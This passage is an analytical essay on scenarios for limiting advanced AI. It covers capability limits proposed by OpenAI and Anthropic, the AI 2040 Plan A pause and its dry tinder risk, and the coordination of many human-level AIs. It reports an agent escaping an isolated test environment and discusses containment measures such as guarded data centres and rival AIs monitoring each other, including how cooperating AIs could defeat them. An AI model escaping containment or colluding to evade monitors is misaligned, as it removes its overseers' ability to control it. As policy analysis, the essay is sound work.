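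Slow adoption might prevent superintelligence by reducing funding for AI development. If customers adopt AI slowly, AI companies earn less, and investors may stop paying for larger models. In Slow Burn, developers respond to the 2028 market correction by concentrating on industrial construction and on products based on their existing models. A funding shortage could prevent superintelligence only if it came before AI could largely automate AI research.

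Kokotajlo accepts part of the argument about institutions. If AIs think 100 times as fast as people, a simple calculation gives centuries of social progress in a year, but he points out that people would still think at their usual speed. He expects the real pace to fall in between, because people would have fast AI assistants to advise them.

### If people agree on limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They weren't calling for a halt. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal has two principles:

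- Limits on how capable superintelligence may be relative to people can loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow.
- Before going past each threshold of ability, a laboratory should have to show that it has adequate safeguards.

The proposal limits how far AI may surpass people, not how much of their work it does, so a company could in principle automate every office in a country without breaking the limit. But Altman and Brockman discuss how capable *superintelligence* should be, so even the first limit could be well above human level. They suggest perplexity as the shared measure, but no perplexity score corresponds to a given lead over the best people.

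Constantin notes that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair for now, because a laboratory can't break a limit that hasn't been given a number. But Altman and Brockman also want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If monitoring failed early, that condition could stop development well before superintelligence.

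OpenAI reportedly hurt its competitive position in September by pausing training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment. A company can evidently pause on its own for a while, but the competitive disadvantage is also why OpenAI wants rules that apply to its rivals.

Dario Amodei published Anthropic's version on the same day. As Landymore reports, he called for a "speed limit" on AI development and said that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The effect of such a wait depends on how fast the research loop already is:

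- If each generation of models takes 90 days, a 14-day wait makes it 104 days, or about 16 percent longer.
- If automation cuts a generation to 10 days, the wait makes it 24 days, so progress is less than half as fast as it would otherwise be.
- However fast the research gets, there can be no more than about 26 generations a year.

A fixed wait therefore matters little at first but could limit an intelligence explosion. But it wouldn't hold AI at any particular level, and Anthropic could keep using older models for research during the wait.

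Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

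*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while preserving access to current, beneficial AI applications. The result would be partial automation, since businesses could keep expanding their use of the AI they already had.

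### A pause at expert level

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a longer and more ambitious pause. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but a deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, but they do predict what would happen if governments carried it out.

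The plan works roughly as follows:

1. The two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They declare where their AI chips are and let each other's inspectors monitor how data centres use them.
2. Companies publish their AI research, so other companies and countries can catch up. They can still keep their customers' conversations private.
3. The governments set a ceiling on AI ability and raise it together.
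4. In the mid-2030s they pause at Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment, the problem of giving AI goals that its makers would endorse.
5. If that work succeeds, development continues towards superintelligence. If it doesn't, the pause can go on indefinitely.

The fourth step is an unusually clear picture of nearly full automation without superintelligence. AI can match the best people at nearly any cognitive task but isn't far beyond them. According to Rodriguez and Cox, growth reaches about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and the governments eventually cap it at one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs, and everyone receives a dividend from the AI economy. If this forecast is roughly right, most of the economic upheaval people associate with superintelligence could happen without it.

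Some of Plan A's numbers fit together poorly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, says the yearly dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, while an economy that doubled every year would only quadruple. The dividend is tied to computing power, which may grow much faster than the rest of the economy, but more computing power doesn't by itself give people more housing. The figures are better read as a sign of how rich Plan A expects society to become than as estimates of what a household could buy.

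The authors reject a permanent halt because they doubt that any deal would last long enough. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties between America and Russia lasted a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. The authors also worry about secret projects. They estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion with the rest. But better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a small, easily hidden cluster.

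The choice between a halt and a slow advance therefore depends on two uncertain judgements. According to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a halt is better if the deal is stable and more capable AI would do little for safety research, while Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and more capable AI would help a lot.

### The temptation to continue

A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can do AI research as well as it can do law or accounting, so its owner can sell its labour to hospitals and banks or use it to build its successor. On the default path in Plan A, where there is no deal, this AI arrives only two months before superintelligence. Hospitals and banks could barely begin to use it in that time. A government that wanted the gains of full automation without superintelligence would need to have limits in place before this AI existed.

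Companies and countries might all prefer that everyone stop at this point, yet each might continue for fear that a rival would. The stronger temptation is military and political power, because the first owner of a superintelligence might be able to overcome every rival's defences. Economic growth may not be a motive, since an economy that already doubles every year hardly needs to grow faster.

A cap on AI ability wouldn't end the rivalry either. In Alexander's example, America's economy grows by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. After ten years, the ratio of America's economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start, even if neither country had superintelligence. This is why Plan A limits growth as well as ability.

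Restricting what companies use their AI for could weaken the temptation. Kokotajlo suggests, for example, that companies might have to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and at most 20 percent for research. But Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. A fifth of it could still run 4 million, if none went to experiments. The rule would slow an intelligence explosion and direct most of the gains from automation to the wider economy, but it probably wouldn't prevent one by itself.

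Kokotajlo argues that Chinese AI progress depends largely on American progress. If so, slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, and fear of China would be a weaker reason to race. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

A long pause risks making a later intelligence explosion faster. Tom Davidson calls this the "dry tinder" problem in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, comparing the plan to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with flammable buildings. Companies would keep building data centres while AI was held just short of an intelligence explosion. If the deal collapsed, they would have far more computing power than in 2029, and an explosion might be ten times as fast. Going from expert-level AI to superintelligence would then take about six days instead of two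 months.

Davidson adds that unused software would make matters worse. Companies would have published algorithms that the deal banned as too dangerous to use, so anyone who abandoned the deal could start using them almost at once. By then, more companies and countries would also have enough computing power to start an explosion.

Plan A proposes that China build its new data centres in Canada and America build its in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other's forces. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips before its rival could seize them, so the new data centres wouldn't outlast the deal. That might work if both governments acted quickly and neither had hidden many chips. But the threat would have to remain credible for years, while both economies came to depend on the machines their governments had promised to destroy.

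The authors put the chance that governments carry out Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if they did.

### Many limited systems

A limit on how capable each AI may be doesn't limit what many of them can do together. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy human-level AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years.

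Those AIs would do 100 billion researcher-years of thinking in one calendar year. The world's workforce of about 3.6 billion people would need 28 years to put in the same time. None of the AIs would be a superintelligence alone, but together they would probably meet Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence. Drexler's specialised services could reach a similar result by dividing up the work.

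The AIs' discoveries might still count as scaled automation, since a human organisation with enough people and time could in principle have made them. No such organisation could exist, so at this scale the distinction between scaled automation and superintelligence matters less for what the AIs can achieve. It may matter more for oversight, because a human expert could follow any one of the AIs' arguments, though people could never read more than a tiny sample of them.

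Plan A therefore needs AIs that are capable enough as a group to solve alignment, which people haven't managed, but that people can still contain if some prove untrustworthy. Alexander describes guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from rival companies that watch for suspicious behaviour. He accepts that these measures wouldn't contain a true superintelligence. A billion AIs that cooperated well enough to solve alignment might also be able to get past the safeguards together.

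But large groups have trouble cooperating. Suppose each AI works all day except for one minute spent keeping up with each colleague. A group of 100 then does the work of 93, a group of 720 does the work of 360, and a group of 1,400 does the work of only 40, because its members spend nearly all their time talking.

Better organisation can avoid most of this overhead. If 100,000 AIs work in teams of ten, with a leader for each team, a higher leader for every ten leaders, and so on, each AI has to keep up with only about ten others, which takes less than 1 percent of its day. But information from the bottom must then pass through five levels of leaders. If 10 percent of the important detail is lost at each level, only 59 percent reaches the top.

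AIs could probably reduce these losses more than people can, for example by copying their memories or working from one shared record. Duplicated mistakes are harder to avoid. If three independent researchers each have a 10 percent chance of making a particular error, the chance that at least two of them make it is 2.8 percent, so a majority vote catches most errors. If copies of one model always make that error together, the chance stays at 10 percent however many copies vote. Copies add least where they share a blind spot, and a single, more capable system could help more there than any number of them.
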